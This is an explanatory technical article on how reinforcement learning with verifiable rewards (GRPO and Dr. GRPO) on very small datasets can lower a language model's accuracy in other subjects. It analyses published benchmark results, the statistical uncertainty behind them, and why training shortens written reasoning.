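# Why reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on very small datasets can erode a model's reasoning in other domains

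## How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works on a handful of problems

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model writes answers to problems, a program checks them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the rewarded answers more likely. Training this way on a handful of problems can sharply raise the model's scores on similar problems, but it can also reduce its ability in other subjects.

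Training often starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. Developers may first tune the model to follow instructions, or they may apply reinforcement learning to it directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older approach, a second model trained on people's preferences scores each answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces that second model with a fixed rule. For mathematics, the rule compares the final answer with a known one, and for code it runs tests. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits RLVR to 2024 work by Lambert and colleagues and describes it as the dominant way to train reasoning models after pretraining.

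### One training step

Each training step starts with a prompt containing a problem and usually an instruction to reason first, then give the answer in a format the checker can recognize. The model writes several completions to the same prompt. Shrestha, Kim and colleagues (2025) sampled ten per problem in *Warm Up Before You Train*. A completion normally contains the model's written reasoning, called a chain of thought, followed by a final answer. The completions differ because the software draws each token at random from the probabilities the model assigns. The checker gives a completion 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

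To turn these marks into a change in the model, the algorithm computes an advantage for each completion: how much better or worse it scored than expected. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most widely used algorithm for RLVR, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and takes the group's own average as the expectation. For completion $i$ in a group of $G$, with rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$, the advantage is

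$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose 3 of 10 completions are correct, so the mean reward is 0.3. When $k$ of $G$ completions are correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is $\sqrt{21}/10$, or about 0.458, in this case. Each correct completion therefore gets an advantage of 0.7 / 0.458, about +1.53, and each wrong one gets −0.3 / 0.458, about −0.65. The ten advantages add up to zero.

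The update then makes the tokens of the correct completions more probable and those of the wrong ones less so. Every token in a completion carries the same advantage. Muddled reasoning that ends in a lucky guess is reinforced as much as a sound derivation, and if the correct completions happen to share a method, a layout or a habit of skipping steps, the update strengthens that too. A clipping rule limits how far one step can push a token's probability. Once the ratio of new to old probability leaves a narrow band around 1, moving it further in the favoured direction does not improve the training objective. This rule does not cap the total change over several hundred steps.

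When all the completions in a group get the same reward, the reward produces no update, because every reward equals the mean. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a more general result. For right-or-wrong rewards, the GRPO update on a problem equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average direction that favours the correct completions and the average direction that favours the wrong ones. The standard deviation is largest when the group is evenly split and zero when it is unanimous. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ completions is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At a 95% success rate and ten completions, that is about 60% of groups. Other problems can still produce updates in a large dataset, but not in a dataset of one problem.

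### Variants and extra terms

The full GRPO objective, which training tries to maximise, averages over the tokens of each completion before it averages over the group:

$$J=\frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{S_1}{L_1}+\dots+\frac{S_G}{L_G}\right)-\beta D_{\text{KL}},\qquad S_i=\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \bar\rho_{i,t}A_i\big)$$

Here $L_i$ is the length of completion $i$ in tokens, $S_i$ is a sum over those tokens, $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio of new to old probability for token $t$, and $\bar\rho_{i,t}$ is the same ratio clipped to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. The $\beta$ term is a penalty explained below.

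*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that two divisions in this recipe distort the training, and proposes a variant without them, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"). One is the division by $L_i$, which makes each token of a long completion count for less and so bears on how long the model's answers become. The other is the division by the standard deviation. In Dr. GRPO the advantage is simply

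$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

so the example above gives +0.7 and −0.3. The difference shows most when a group is nearly unanimous. With 9 of 10 correct, GRPO assigns the lone wrong completion an advantage of −3.0, and Dr. GRPO assigns it −0.9. In Bay and Yearick's terms, the multiplier on the update is the standard deviation under GRPO and its square under Dr. GRPO. As a model goes from 3 correct in 10 to 9 in 10, the multiplier falls from 0.46 to 0.30 under GRPO and from 0.21 to 0.09 under Dr. GRPO. Training with Dr. GRPO therefore fades faster on problems that the model has nearly mastered, a situation that very small datasets reach early. Shrestha and colleagues used Dr. GRPO.

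Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm on which GRPO is based, estimates the expected reward with a second network, the value network, which is trained alongside the model to predict the reward from the text so far. This lets the advantage vary from token to token, but it requires holding in memory and training a second model of about the same size. GRPO has no value network, but it needs several completions per problem because it calculates each completion's advantage entirely by comparison with the others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives this as the reason GRPO runs often sample far more completions per problem.

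The KL penalty is an optional training term that matters for what happens outside the trained subject. It discourages the model's output probabilities from moving away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was when training began. A common estimate of the penalty for each token is $q - \log q - 1$, where $q$ is the reference model's probability for that token divided by the current model's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they diverge. A coefficient, $\beta$, sets the penalty's weight. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, but many later runs use far less or none, and Shrestha and colleagues set it to zero. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* gives the usual justification for dropping the penalty. A learned reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, so the penalty keeps the model within that range, but a rule that compares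 answers stays valid however much the model changes.

That argument holds for the reward, but it doesn't cover the model's other abilities, which the checker never tests. The KL penalty doesn't protect those abilities directly either, because the algorithm computes it on completions to the training problems. When a model is trained on code, the penalty directly limits changes in how it writes code, but only indirectly limits changes in how it does algebra.

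The entropy bonus rewards varied output. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it is near zero when one token has nearly all the probability. Without some variety, the completions in a group are alike and receive the same reward, so learning stalls. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this loss of variety is more severe when training data are scarce.

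### Filling a batch with one problem

Training software handles problems in batches, and a very small dataset (here, one to about 100 distinct problems) may not fill even one batch, so researchers repeat the problems. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, filled a batch of 128 with copies of a single mathematics problem and sampled eight completions per copy, so the model attempted that problem 1,024 times in every step. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, also filled a batch of 128 with one problem but sampled 16 completions per copy, which comes to about 287,000 attempts over their 140 steps. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, repeated each of eight problems eight times to fill a batch of 64.

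Supervised training on a single worked solution would lead to rote learning, because it pushes the model towards the same string of tokens thousands of times. In RLVR, the problem and its final answer stay fixed, but the model writes new text between them on each attempt. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this should protect against overfitting. Random sampling varies the completions within a step, and the model changes between steps, so later completions come from a different distribution than earlier ones.

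Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can overfit, despite the claim that it does not. The model that Wang and colleagues trained on one problem eventually overfit it, though only after about 1,400 steps and more than a million attempts. Sampling fresh completions prevents the model from copying a fixed text, but its range of approaches can still narrow because the completions come from the model itself. Once it favours one approach, most new samples will use that approach.

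### What counts as erosion

Erosion here means a fall in accuracy on domains that the training problems did not come from, such as mathematics or history for a model trained on programming problems. The fall is measured against the same model just before reinforcement learning. If supervised training on written reasoning came first, the baseline should be the model after that stage. Comparing with the original base model would mix the effects of the two stages and could hide a loss.

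*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) defines catastrophic forgetting, an older term for a related problem, as the loss of performance on earlier tasks after training on later ones. In erosion, the ability at risk usually comes from pretraining rather than from an earlier reinforcement-learning task. The term "erosion" also doesn't specify a cause. A model's mathematics score may fall because it can no longer do the algebra, because it has stopped writing out its steps, or because it puts its answer where the checker cannot find it.

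Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* that a model's average accuracy can rise even as it starts to fail problems it used to solve. A model that stops solving 40 problems and starts solving 40 others shows no erosion by the definition above, although its abilities have shifted. Better formatting can also hide losses. Base models often fail to present answers properly, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gain from some of their training problems to fixing this. If the fix carries over to other subjects, it raises scores there and may hide a decline in reasoning.

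Most of the measurements use a small set of public tests:

- MATH500 consists of 500 competition mathematics problems from the larger MATH benchmark, with final answers that a program can check.
- HumanEval+ has 164 hand-written programming problems with unit tests. Shrestha and colleagues took 50 of them for training, which left 114 for testing, so one problem is worth almost a full percentage point.
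- MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions in 14 categories, among them physics, law and history, and mixes factual recall with reasoning.
- ARC is a collection of multiple-choice school science questions, split into an Easy and a Challenge set.
- GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level; researchers mostly use its hardest subset, GPQA-Diamond.

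### How the question arose

Two papers from April 2025 showed that RLVR can work with very little data. Fatemi and colleagues trained with PPO on as few as four problems, mainly to study the length of a model's answers. Wang and colleagues used a single problem and roughly doubled a small model's MATH500 score. Both papers dealt mostly with mathematics, and both were optimistic. In May 2025, Shrestha and colleagues trained models on 50 to 100 problems from one subject and tested them on other subjects. Some scores rose and others fell. One base model's mathematics score dropped 13.8 points after training on 50 programming problems.

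The two lines of work did not use the same models, which complicates comparison. Wang and colleagues worked mainly with Alibaba's mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math models, at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They also tested Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. In 2026 Rahman and colleagues trained general and mathematical Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and Llama models of 3 and 8 billion, on datasets of 8 to 2,048 problems, while Li and colleagues mainly used the general Qwen2.5-7B base model. Researchers have also tested models that take images. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports mostly gains, and one loss of a single point, after training Qwen2-VL models of 2 and 7 billion parameters on 16 examples.

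All of these are small open models. Shrestha and colleagues applied supervised training to models of up to 14 billion parameters, but because of limited computing power they used reinforcement learning on only one, Qwen2.5-3B. All their measurements of erosion come from that model.

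## What a 3-billion-parameter model lost after training on 50 to 100 problems

In a paper published in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing, Shrestha and colleagues tested whether a warm-up, a round of supervised training on long written reasoning, makes reinforcement learning work better when problems are scarce. For comparison, they also trained the plain Qwen2.5-3B base model without a warm-up. They tested every model on subjects outside the training set. The losses, which the study was not designed to measure, appeared in the comparison runs.

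### The four runs

The researchers trained the base model four separate times, always from the same starting point and each time on a different subject:

- 100 competition problems from MATH
- 50 programming problems from HumanEval+
- 100 of the 1,299 physics questions in MMLU-Pro
- 100 of the 381 history questions in MMLU-Pro

The researchers did not filter the problems for difficulty or usefulness. By contrast, the one-problem experiments of Wang and colleagues and of Li, Huang and colleagues used carefully chosen training problems.

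All four runs used Dr. GRPO with ten completions per problem, no KL penalty and a learning rate of one millionth. The published batch settings imply roughly ten problems per update. At that rate, the model went through the whole coding set every five updates. The physics run reached its best score after 200 updates, when the model had trained on each question about 20 times and generated about 200 answers to it. That is heavy repetition by ordinary standards, though much less than in the one-problem experiments.

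Shrestha and colleagues used nearly the same prompt in training and testing. For each test question, they sampled four answers with the same randomness settings as in training and averaged the results.

### Scores before and after

The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the change from the base model in brackets. The ± figures are standard deviations across the four rounds of test answers.

| Training set | MATH | HumanEval+ | MMLU-Pro | Trained MMLU-Pro subject |
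|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 43.8 ± 0.8 | 32.5 ± 1.2 | 29.2 ± 0.3 | Physics 24.4 ± 2.6; history 24.9 ± 4.8 |
| 50 coding problems | 30.0 ± 0.9 (−13.8) | 56.8 ± 3.8 (+24.3) | 27.4 ± 0.9 (−1.8) | – |
| 100 MATH problems | 57.8 ± 1.9 (+14.0) | 25.7 ± 4.4 (−6.8) | 28.8 ± 0.2 (−0.4) | – |
| 100 history questions | 35.3 ± 1.0 (−8.5) | 37.1 ± 3.2 (+4.6) | 35.3 ± 0.2 (+6.1) | History 39.7 ± 1.9 (+14.8) |
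| 100 physics questions | 46.8 ± 0.9 (+3.0) | 38.4 ± 3.0 (+5.9) | 36.0 ± 0.3 (+6.8) | Physics 33.6 ± 1.1 (+9.2) |

The coding run produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. After it, the model solved about 65 of the 114 programming test problems, up from about 37. Its score on a 500-problem mathematics test fell from 43.8% to 30.0%, or from 219 problems solved to about 150. The unweighted average of the three main test scores still rose from 35.2 to 38.1, so a developer who tracked only the average would have considered the run a success.

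Training on mathematics had a milder version of the same effect in the other direction, raising MATH by 14 points and lowering coding by 6.8, while MMLU-Pro hardly changed. Training on history improved coding and MMLU-Pro but lowered MATH by 8.5 points. Training on physics raised every score.

Erosion was common in these runs but not universal. There are eight comparisons in which a model trained on one subject was tested on another, excluding MMLU-Pro for the physics and history runs, which trained on part of it. Scores fell in five and rose in three, and one of the five drops was only 0.4 points.

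Shrestha and colleagues suggest that RLVR may push a model towards rules of thumb that suit only one subject, and they note that its answers usually became shorter. They also write that the losses were largest after training on the reasoning-heavy subjects, mathematics and coding. Their results only partly support this. The coding run did the most damage, but the next largest loss came after training on history, the most factual of the four subjects.

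The paper's explanation for the physics run is that physics questions mix calculation with recall, and that this variety protects other abilities. That may be right, but physics problems also involve a good deal of algebra and arithmetic, so the run may have exercised some of the skills that MATH tests. A single physics run isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

### A loss assigned to the wrong test

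Shrestha and colleagues mistakenly write in the text of their paper that training on history lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 8.5 points. In their results table, MMLU-Pro rises by 6.1 points in that run, and MATH falls by 8.5.

The table is almost certainly right. MATH goes from 43.8 to 35.3, a difference of exactly 8.5. An 8.5-point fall on MMLU-Pro would have left it at 20.7, a number that appears nowhere in the table. Both tests happened to finish at 35.3, which may be how the mix-up came about. (The physics run has a smaller mismatch: the text puts its gain at 10.0 points, the table at 9.2.)

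The table shows that the model got better at multiple-choice questions in general and worse at competition mathematics. The sentence as printed instead describes a model that trained on one part of a broad test and then did worse on the test as a whole.

MMLU-Pro also includes history and physics questions, so it isn't an entirely separate domain for the runs trained on those subjects. But physics makes up only roughly 11% of its about 12,000 questions, and history 3%. If the test followed those proportions, the 9.2-point gain in physics would add about 1 point to the overall score, and the 14.8-point gain in history about half a point. The actual rises were 6.8 and 6.1 points, so most of the improvement came from other subjects. Those subjects share the multiple-choice format with the training questions. Some of the rise could come from the model getting used to that format, but it's unclear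 from the scores alone how much.

### How far to trust the numbers

The ± figures show how much each score varied when the same trained model answered the same questions four times. They reflect the randomness in sampling answers, but not the variation that would come from using different test questions or repeating the training run.

The effect of the choice of questions can be estimated. If a model's true success rate is $p$, its score on $n$ questions has a standard error of about

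$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 500 mathematics problems, the standard error of the score is 2.2 points before the coding run and 2.0 after it, and the standard error of the difference is about 3.0. The 13.8-point loss is more than four times that, so an unlucky set of test questions is not a plausible explanation. The 8.5-point loss after history training is nearly three times its standard error.

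Coding scores are much less certain because there were only 114 test problems. The standard error of the difference is about 6 points, and the loss after mathematics training was 6.8 points, or about eight problems. The coding gains of 4.6 points after history training and 5.9 after physics training are no more certain. This standard error is somewhat too large, since both models answered the same questions and each score averages four attempts. Even so, the evidence that mathematics training harmed coding is much weaker than the evidence that coding training harmed mathematics.

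Luck in training is harder to account for. The result of reinforcement learning depends on the order of the problems, on which completions the model happens to sample early on, and, in a run on 50 problems, on which 50 are used. Measuring this variation requires repeating the training, and the ± figures don't include repeated runs. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026), a study of training on several subjects at once, uses a more careful procedure. For its main results, it averages three training runs, repeats many of the tests, and always uses the last saved version of the model rather than one picked for its high scores.

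*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model four times to produce counterexamples to false mathematical statements, and the model's MATH500 scores after reinforcement learning had a standard deviation of 1 to 2 points. If repeated coding runs varied that little, a 13.8-point loss would be far too large to attribute to chance. But they may vary more, because one unusual problem can have a large influence when there are so few. Different draws of 50 problems might well do different amounts of damage.

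Finding out would be cheap. The researchers report that the coding run took three and a half hours on six GPUs rented at $2.99 an hour each, or about $63 in total. Repeating it ten times, with a different set of problems each time, would cost less than $700, not counting the testing.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size. Shrestha and colleagues trained on the full set of 7,500 MATH problems too, but they report results on other subjects only for the runs with 50 or 100 problems. We therefore can't tell whether more math problems would have preserved the model's coding ability or harmed it further. The coding set was also half the size of the others, so the run with the biggest loss differed from the others in both subject and size.

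The accuracy figures also can't show how much of the loss comes from worse reasoning and how much from correct answers that the mathematics checker could not parse.

### Attempts to find the same losses elsewhere

No one seems to have repeated the coding run, which trained a general base model on about 50 programming problems and then tested it on mathematics. The closest experiment is in *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which trained the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model on 12,000 coding problems, about 240 times as many. It used the same learning rate, a very similar prompt, and the same randomness settings at test time.

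Li, Pan and colleagues' base model also got worse at mathematics, falling from 56.4% to 50.8% on MATH500 and solving two problems instead of three on a 30-problem competition test. Its score fell from 17.9% to 13.9% on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out who is lying, but rose from 0.3% to 31.2% on a set of logic-grid puzzles. After examining the outputs, the researchers attributed the losses at least partly to inconsistent answer formats, which kept the checker from finding correct answers.

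This is a partial replication at best. The base model's loss of 5.6 points on 500 problems is in the same direction, but it is less than twice its standard error. The instruction-tuned version of the model improved in mathematics, from 69.0% to 72.0%, when the same team trained it on the same coding problems.

The loss in coding after training on mathematics was also uneven. After training on 10,000 general mathematics problems, their base model rose from 70.1% to 82.0% on HumanEval, the original version of HumanEval+, but fell from 64.8% to 39.2% on MBPP, another set of short programming tasks. Whether coding appeared to improve or decline therefore depended on the test. Training on 10,000 Countdown problems, where the task is to combine given numbers into a target, lowered both scores, to 23.8% on HumanEval and 35.4% on MBPP. The drop on HumanEval was larger than any loss in the 3-billion-parameter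 study, and it followed training on a hundred times as many problems.

### Small datasets that did no visible harm

The best evidence that such losses are not a general rule comes from Rahman and colleagues. They trained models on eight problems at a time, using mathematics, science and graph puzzles, and scores on another subject rose in all eight combinations of model and subject they list. The general Qwen2.5-1.5B model gained 7.0 points on hard science questions after training on eight mathematics problems. After eight science problems it gained 32.3 points on MATH500, slightly more than the 32.1 it gained from eight mathematics problems. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained less, 3.9 points in science and 7.3 in mathematics.

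Three differences keep this from directly contradicting the earlier study. Rahman and colleagues never trained on code, which did the most damage in that study. Their training objective includes a KL penalty. They also took these scores at the step where the training reward levelled off, which might be before any damage occurs. Still, the results show that training on a tiny dataset doesn't always harm performance in other subjects, even in models smaller than the one that lost 13.8 points.

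Experiments that trained on one problem gave broadly similar results. Li, Huang and colleagues report that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology as well. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on single logic puzzles. The models got better at the type of puzzle they were trained on, but their performance on other types neither improved much nor collapsed. The other tests were also logic puzzles, so the experiment provides little evidence about mathematics or code.

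### Larger single-subject runs

Studies that train on thousands of problems from one subject more often find improvement in other subjects. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer and slightly larger model, on 5,000 mathematics problems. Its coding scores rose from 58.5% to 82.9% on HumanEval and from 44.1% to 61.1% on MBPP, while its score in graduate-level science stayed at 43.4%. In *Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's report on its reasoning models, a 24-billion-parameter model gained 15.6 points in coding after training on mathematics alone. Training on coding alone raised its mathematics score by 17.5 points, whereas the 3-billion-parameter model got worse at mathematics after training on coding.

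*REASONING GYM* (2025), which introduced a collection of computer-generated reasoning tasks, repeated each cross-subject measurement three times. Training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8 percentage points, even though the model did poorly at the games. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training on other subjects improved results in mathematics, code and science, but mainly on easier tests, including MATH500 and HumanEval. Gains were much smaller on harder mathematics and code tests, and in subjects that are rare in pretraining data, such as logic and tables.

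Some of these gains are probably less impressive than they look, because the starting scores were artificially low. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same Qwen3-4B-Base model on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects at a time, and scores in the other three always improved. But the model began at around 40% on MATH500, against 71.6% in *Where and What to Reward?*, and at about 10% on GPQA, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A score below chance points mostly to answers the grader couldn't read, a problem almost any training can fix. The Qwen3 model in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* likewise began at 13% on MATH500, largely because it ignored the answer template. Supervised training raised its score to 55%, and reinforcement learning added only the last 10 points, to reach 65%.

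A second experiment by Yang and colleagues shows how much the starting point matters. Mathematics training raised the untrained model's GPQA score from 10.7% to 19.6%, but when the model had first been trained on science, the same kind of training lowered its score from 38.3% to 25.4%. The final scores are less than 6 points apart, but the first is an 8.9-point gain and the second a 12.9-point loss. A low score can't drop much, and many of the reported gains come from models that started with low scores. Qwen2.5-3B was solving more than 40% of MATH problems before its coding run, so its score could drop further.

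## Why training shortens written reasoning, and whether brevity causes the loss

After its coding run, the 3-billion-parameter model wrote less than half as much on each mathematics problem as before. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that such shortening may reflect shallower reasoning, which would make brevity a cause of the lost accuracy. This is plausible because a model that skips steps can't catch the errors in them. But the reward in these runs depended only on the final answer, not on length, so the shortening still needs to be explained.

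### How PPO favours short correct answers and long wrong ones

Fatemi and colleagues derive a preference about length from the way PPO assigns credit. PPO usually computes advantages with a method called generalised advantage estimation, which passes credit for the final reward backwards through the completion and shrinks it by a factor λ at every token. With λ = 0.95, a token 20 places from the end receives about 36% of the credit, and a token 100 places from the end receives less than 1%. For a long completion the total comes to R/(1−λ), or 20R, whatever the length. The software then averages over all T tokens, which gives a loss of roughly

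$$L \approx -\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

Here R is the final reward minus the value network's estimate just before the last token. Fatemi and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong one, with −1 if the model did not put its answer in a box. If the value estimate is zero, the losses are:

| Completion | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (R = 1) | −0.04 | −0.02 |
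| Wrong (R = −0.5) | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Because training lowers the loss, it favors shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones. A model's answers should therefore get shorter if most of them are correct and longer if most are wrong.

The formula leaves out an error term that can be as large as 20 times the biggest change in the value estimate from one token to the next. For a correct answer of 1,000 tokens, the main term is 0.02, so the formula guarantees the sign of the loss only if the estimate never changes by more than 0.001 per token. This limit assumes the worst case, since upward and downward changes partly cancel, but the result is less certain for long completions than for short ones.

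The preference also depends on how PPO is implemented. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* examined five open-source implementations and found that all of them divide the loss by the completion's length, although PPO's published objective does not. Without that division, the total is about −20R for both lengths and the preference disappears, so Fatemi and colleagues' result describes PPO as people commonly run it.

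### Two theorems about GRPO

For GRPO, Fatemi and colleagues prove a "prolixity" theorem and a "conciseness" theorem. The prolixity theorem concerns the special token that ends a completion. If a completion stopped after 500 tokens and only the probability of stopping at that point changes, raising that probability lowers the loss when the advantage is positive, and reducing it lowers the loss when the advantage is negative. GRPO therefore makes the model more likely to stop where a correct completion stopped and to continue where a wrong one stopped.

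This covers only the last token. The same update also raises the probability of the 499 earlier tokens in the correct completion, at each of which the model continued when it could have stopped. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether answers get shorter overall. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't favor the shorter of two correct answers.

The conciseness theorem covers that case. It compares two correct completions to the same problem, with equal advantages, and assumes that the first token determines which one the model writes. GRPO divides each completion's contribution by its length. If both openings were equally likely under the model, and clipping affects neither, the update generally pushes about twice as hard towards the opening of a 500-token answer as towards that of a 1,000-token answer. A factor that depends on the network's internal structure can weaken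 or even reverse this effect. The theorem doesn't specify the factor's size, but Fatemi and colleagues conclude from their experiments that it matters little.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, the paper that introduced Dr. GRPO, had already attributed both tendencies to the division by length. Fatemi and colleagues object that this explanation accounts only for the denominator. A longer completion also adds terms to the sum in the numerator, so the two effects offset each other.

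They are right that the loss is about the same at any length when every token has the same advantage. But the gradient determines how the model changes, and it weights each token by the advantage divided by the answer's length. With an advantage of −0.65, each token gets a weight of −0.0013 in a 500-token wrong answer and half that in a 1,000-token one, so longer wrong answers are penalized less per token. The conciseness theorem relies on the same division, so the two papers disagree less about the mechanism than the objection suggests. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also attributes the bias to spreading the advantage over a completion's tokens, and found that much of the growth in length came from wrong answers.

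The papers differ more over what to do about this preference. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* treats it as a flaw and removes it. Fatemi and colleagues use it to make models concise by training them on problems they can already solve some of the time.

### Tests on four problems at a time

Fatemi and colleagues tested their account on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to write long reasoning. For one PPO run, they chose four olympiad problems that the model never solved, even with extensive sampling, so the reward stayed at −0.5. The loss fell as the model's completions grew longer.

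They call this direct evidence that the loss drives the growth in length. The evidence is weaker than that, because the loss is an average over the completion's tokens. With a constant negative reward, the loss would fall whenever completions got longer, whatever the reason. The run does show that answers can get longer even when there are no successes to reinforce the extra text.

For problems within the model's reach, they used three sets of four from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition with 30 problems a year. The model's average success rates on the sets were 37.5%, 25% and 16%. With both PPO and GRPO, accuracy rose on every set while completions got shorter. The sets are not fully independent, because the middle one shares two problems with each of the others.

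Larger runs often lengthen written reasoning instead. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) tracked ordinary RLVR and found that answers grew longer throughout training, even on easy questions where accuracy hardly changed. This is consistent with Fatemi and colleagues' account, because a large dataset usually contains problems that the model keeps failing, and those failures push towards longer answers. With a very small set of solvable problems, that push soon ends.

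### What shortened the answers under Dr. GRPO

Shrestha and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by answer length, so the conciseness theorem doesn't carry over to the four runs with measured erosion. Dr. GRPO reinforces two equally likely openings equally if both lead to correct answers, however long those answers are. This is an inference from the formulas, and neither team reports it. The prolixity theorem still applies because it depends only on the sign of the advantage, but on its own it doesn't predict shorter answers.

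The reward can still favour short answers indirectly if they are correct more often. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) distinguishes this effect, which can also favour long answers, from length preferences built into the loss. The training data can determine whether answers get longer or shorter. In that paper, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model's answers grew longer when it was trained on two datasets together, but their length collapsed when it was trained on one of the two alone.

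Under Dr. GRPO, then, answers should get shorter if a problem's correct completions tend to be shorter than its wrong ones, as they usually are for reasoning models. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Song and Zheng, 2025) examined the same 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model on AIME 2024. The model's correct answers averaged about 22,000 characters and its wrong ones about 53,000. Some of the gap arises because hard problems tend to produce answers that are both long and wrong. But correct answers were usually shorter even within the same problem, which matters because GRPO and Dr. GRPO compare completions only within a problem.

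*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers a related explanation: short reasoning may score better early in training because base models learned to predict text without writing out reasoning first. The paper found evidence for this in models rewarded according to the log-probability they gave the reference answer. But standard reinforcement learning did not produce the same early dip in reasoning length, so this explanation can't simply be applied to the four runs.

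The subject of the training problems also affects answer length. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* trained on 3,000 problems from one subject at a time. Answers became shorter in code, logic and table problems, longer in mathematics and science, and stayed about the same in simulation tasks. This pattern fits the shortening in Shrestha and colleagues' coding run but not in their mathematics run. Dr. GRPO does not always shorten answers either. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, it lengthened a 1.5-billion-parameter base model's answers to mathematics problems as the reward rose.

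Runaway completions may explain part of the difference. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 697 tokens on mathematics problems, with a standard deviation of 85 tokens across the four rounds of test answers. For an average over 500 problems to vary that much, individual answers to a problem must vary by roughly

$$85 \times \sqrt{500} \approx 1{,}900 \text{ tokens}$$

That is far more than the average, which suggests that there were a few extremely long completions among many ordinary ones. If 5% of them had reached 8,192 tokens, the limit during training, they alone would have added about 410 tokens to the average. After the coding run, the same calculation gives a variation of only about 480 tokens. Four rounds allow only a rough estimate, but the average lengths on the other two tests also varied less between rounds after the coding run. Some of the apparent shortening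 probably came from the model learning to stop rather than from leaving out steps.

### Length and accuracy in the four runs

The table shows the average completion length in tokens after each run, with the change in accuracy, in percentage points, in brackets.

| Training set | MATH | HumanEval+ | MMLU-Pro | Trained MMLU-Pro subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 697 | 313 | 310 | Physics 448; history 207 |
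| 50 coding problems | 328 (−13.8) | 172 (+24.3) | 81 (−1.8) | – |
| 100 MATH problems | 504 (+14.0) | 308 (−6.8) | 272 (−0.4) | – |
| 100 history questions | 498 (−8.5) | 200 (+4.6) | 278 (+6.1) | History 361 (+14.8) |
| 100 physics questions | 601 (+3.0) | 257 (+5.9) | 275 (+6.8) | Physics 460 (+9.2) |

The best evidence that brevity causes the loss is in the mathematics column. In three runs, accuracy was lower the more training shortened the answers. Physics training shortened them by 14%, and accuracy rose by 3 points. History training shortened them by 29%, and accuracy fell by 8.5 points. Coding training shortened them by 53%, and accuracy fell by 13.8 points.

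Shorter answers alone don't explain the damage from the history run. After the run on mathematics, the model wrote 504 tokens per mathematics problem, almost exactly as many as after the history run. Yet its accuracy was 57.8% after the mathematics run and 35.3% after the history run. Training on mathematics naturally helps with mathematics, but the comparison shows that about 500 tokens per problem were enough for this model to beat its original score.

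The coding scores don't support the brevity explanation either. After mathematics training, coding accuracy fell by 6.8 points, although answers stayed almost the same length. After history and physics training, answers were 36% and 18% shorter, respectively, and accuracy rose. This evidence is weak because each change in accuracy is only about the size of its standard error.

On MMLU-Pro, the coding run cut the average answer by 74%, to 81 tokens (a few sentences), but accuracy fell by only 1.8 points. Many MMLU-Pro questions test recall and need little working, so this small loss is consistent with the idea that brevity hurts only on problems with several steps. The overall score could also hide a larger loss on the mathematics questions if accuracy rose on others.

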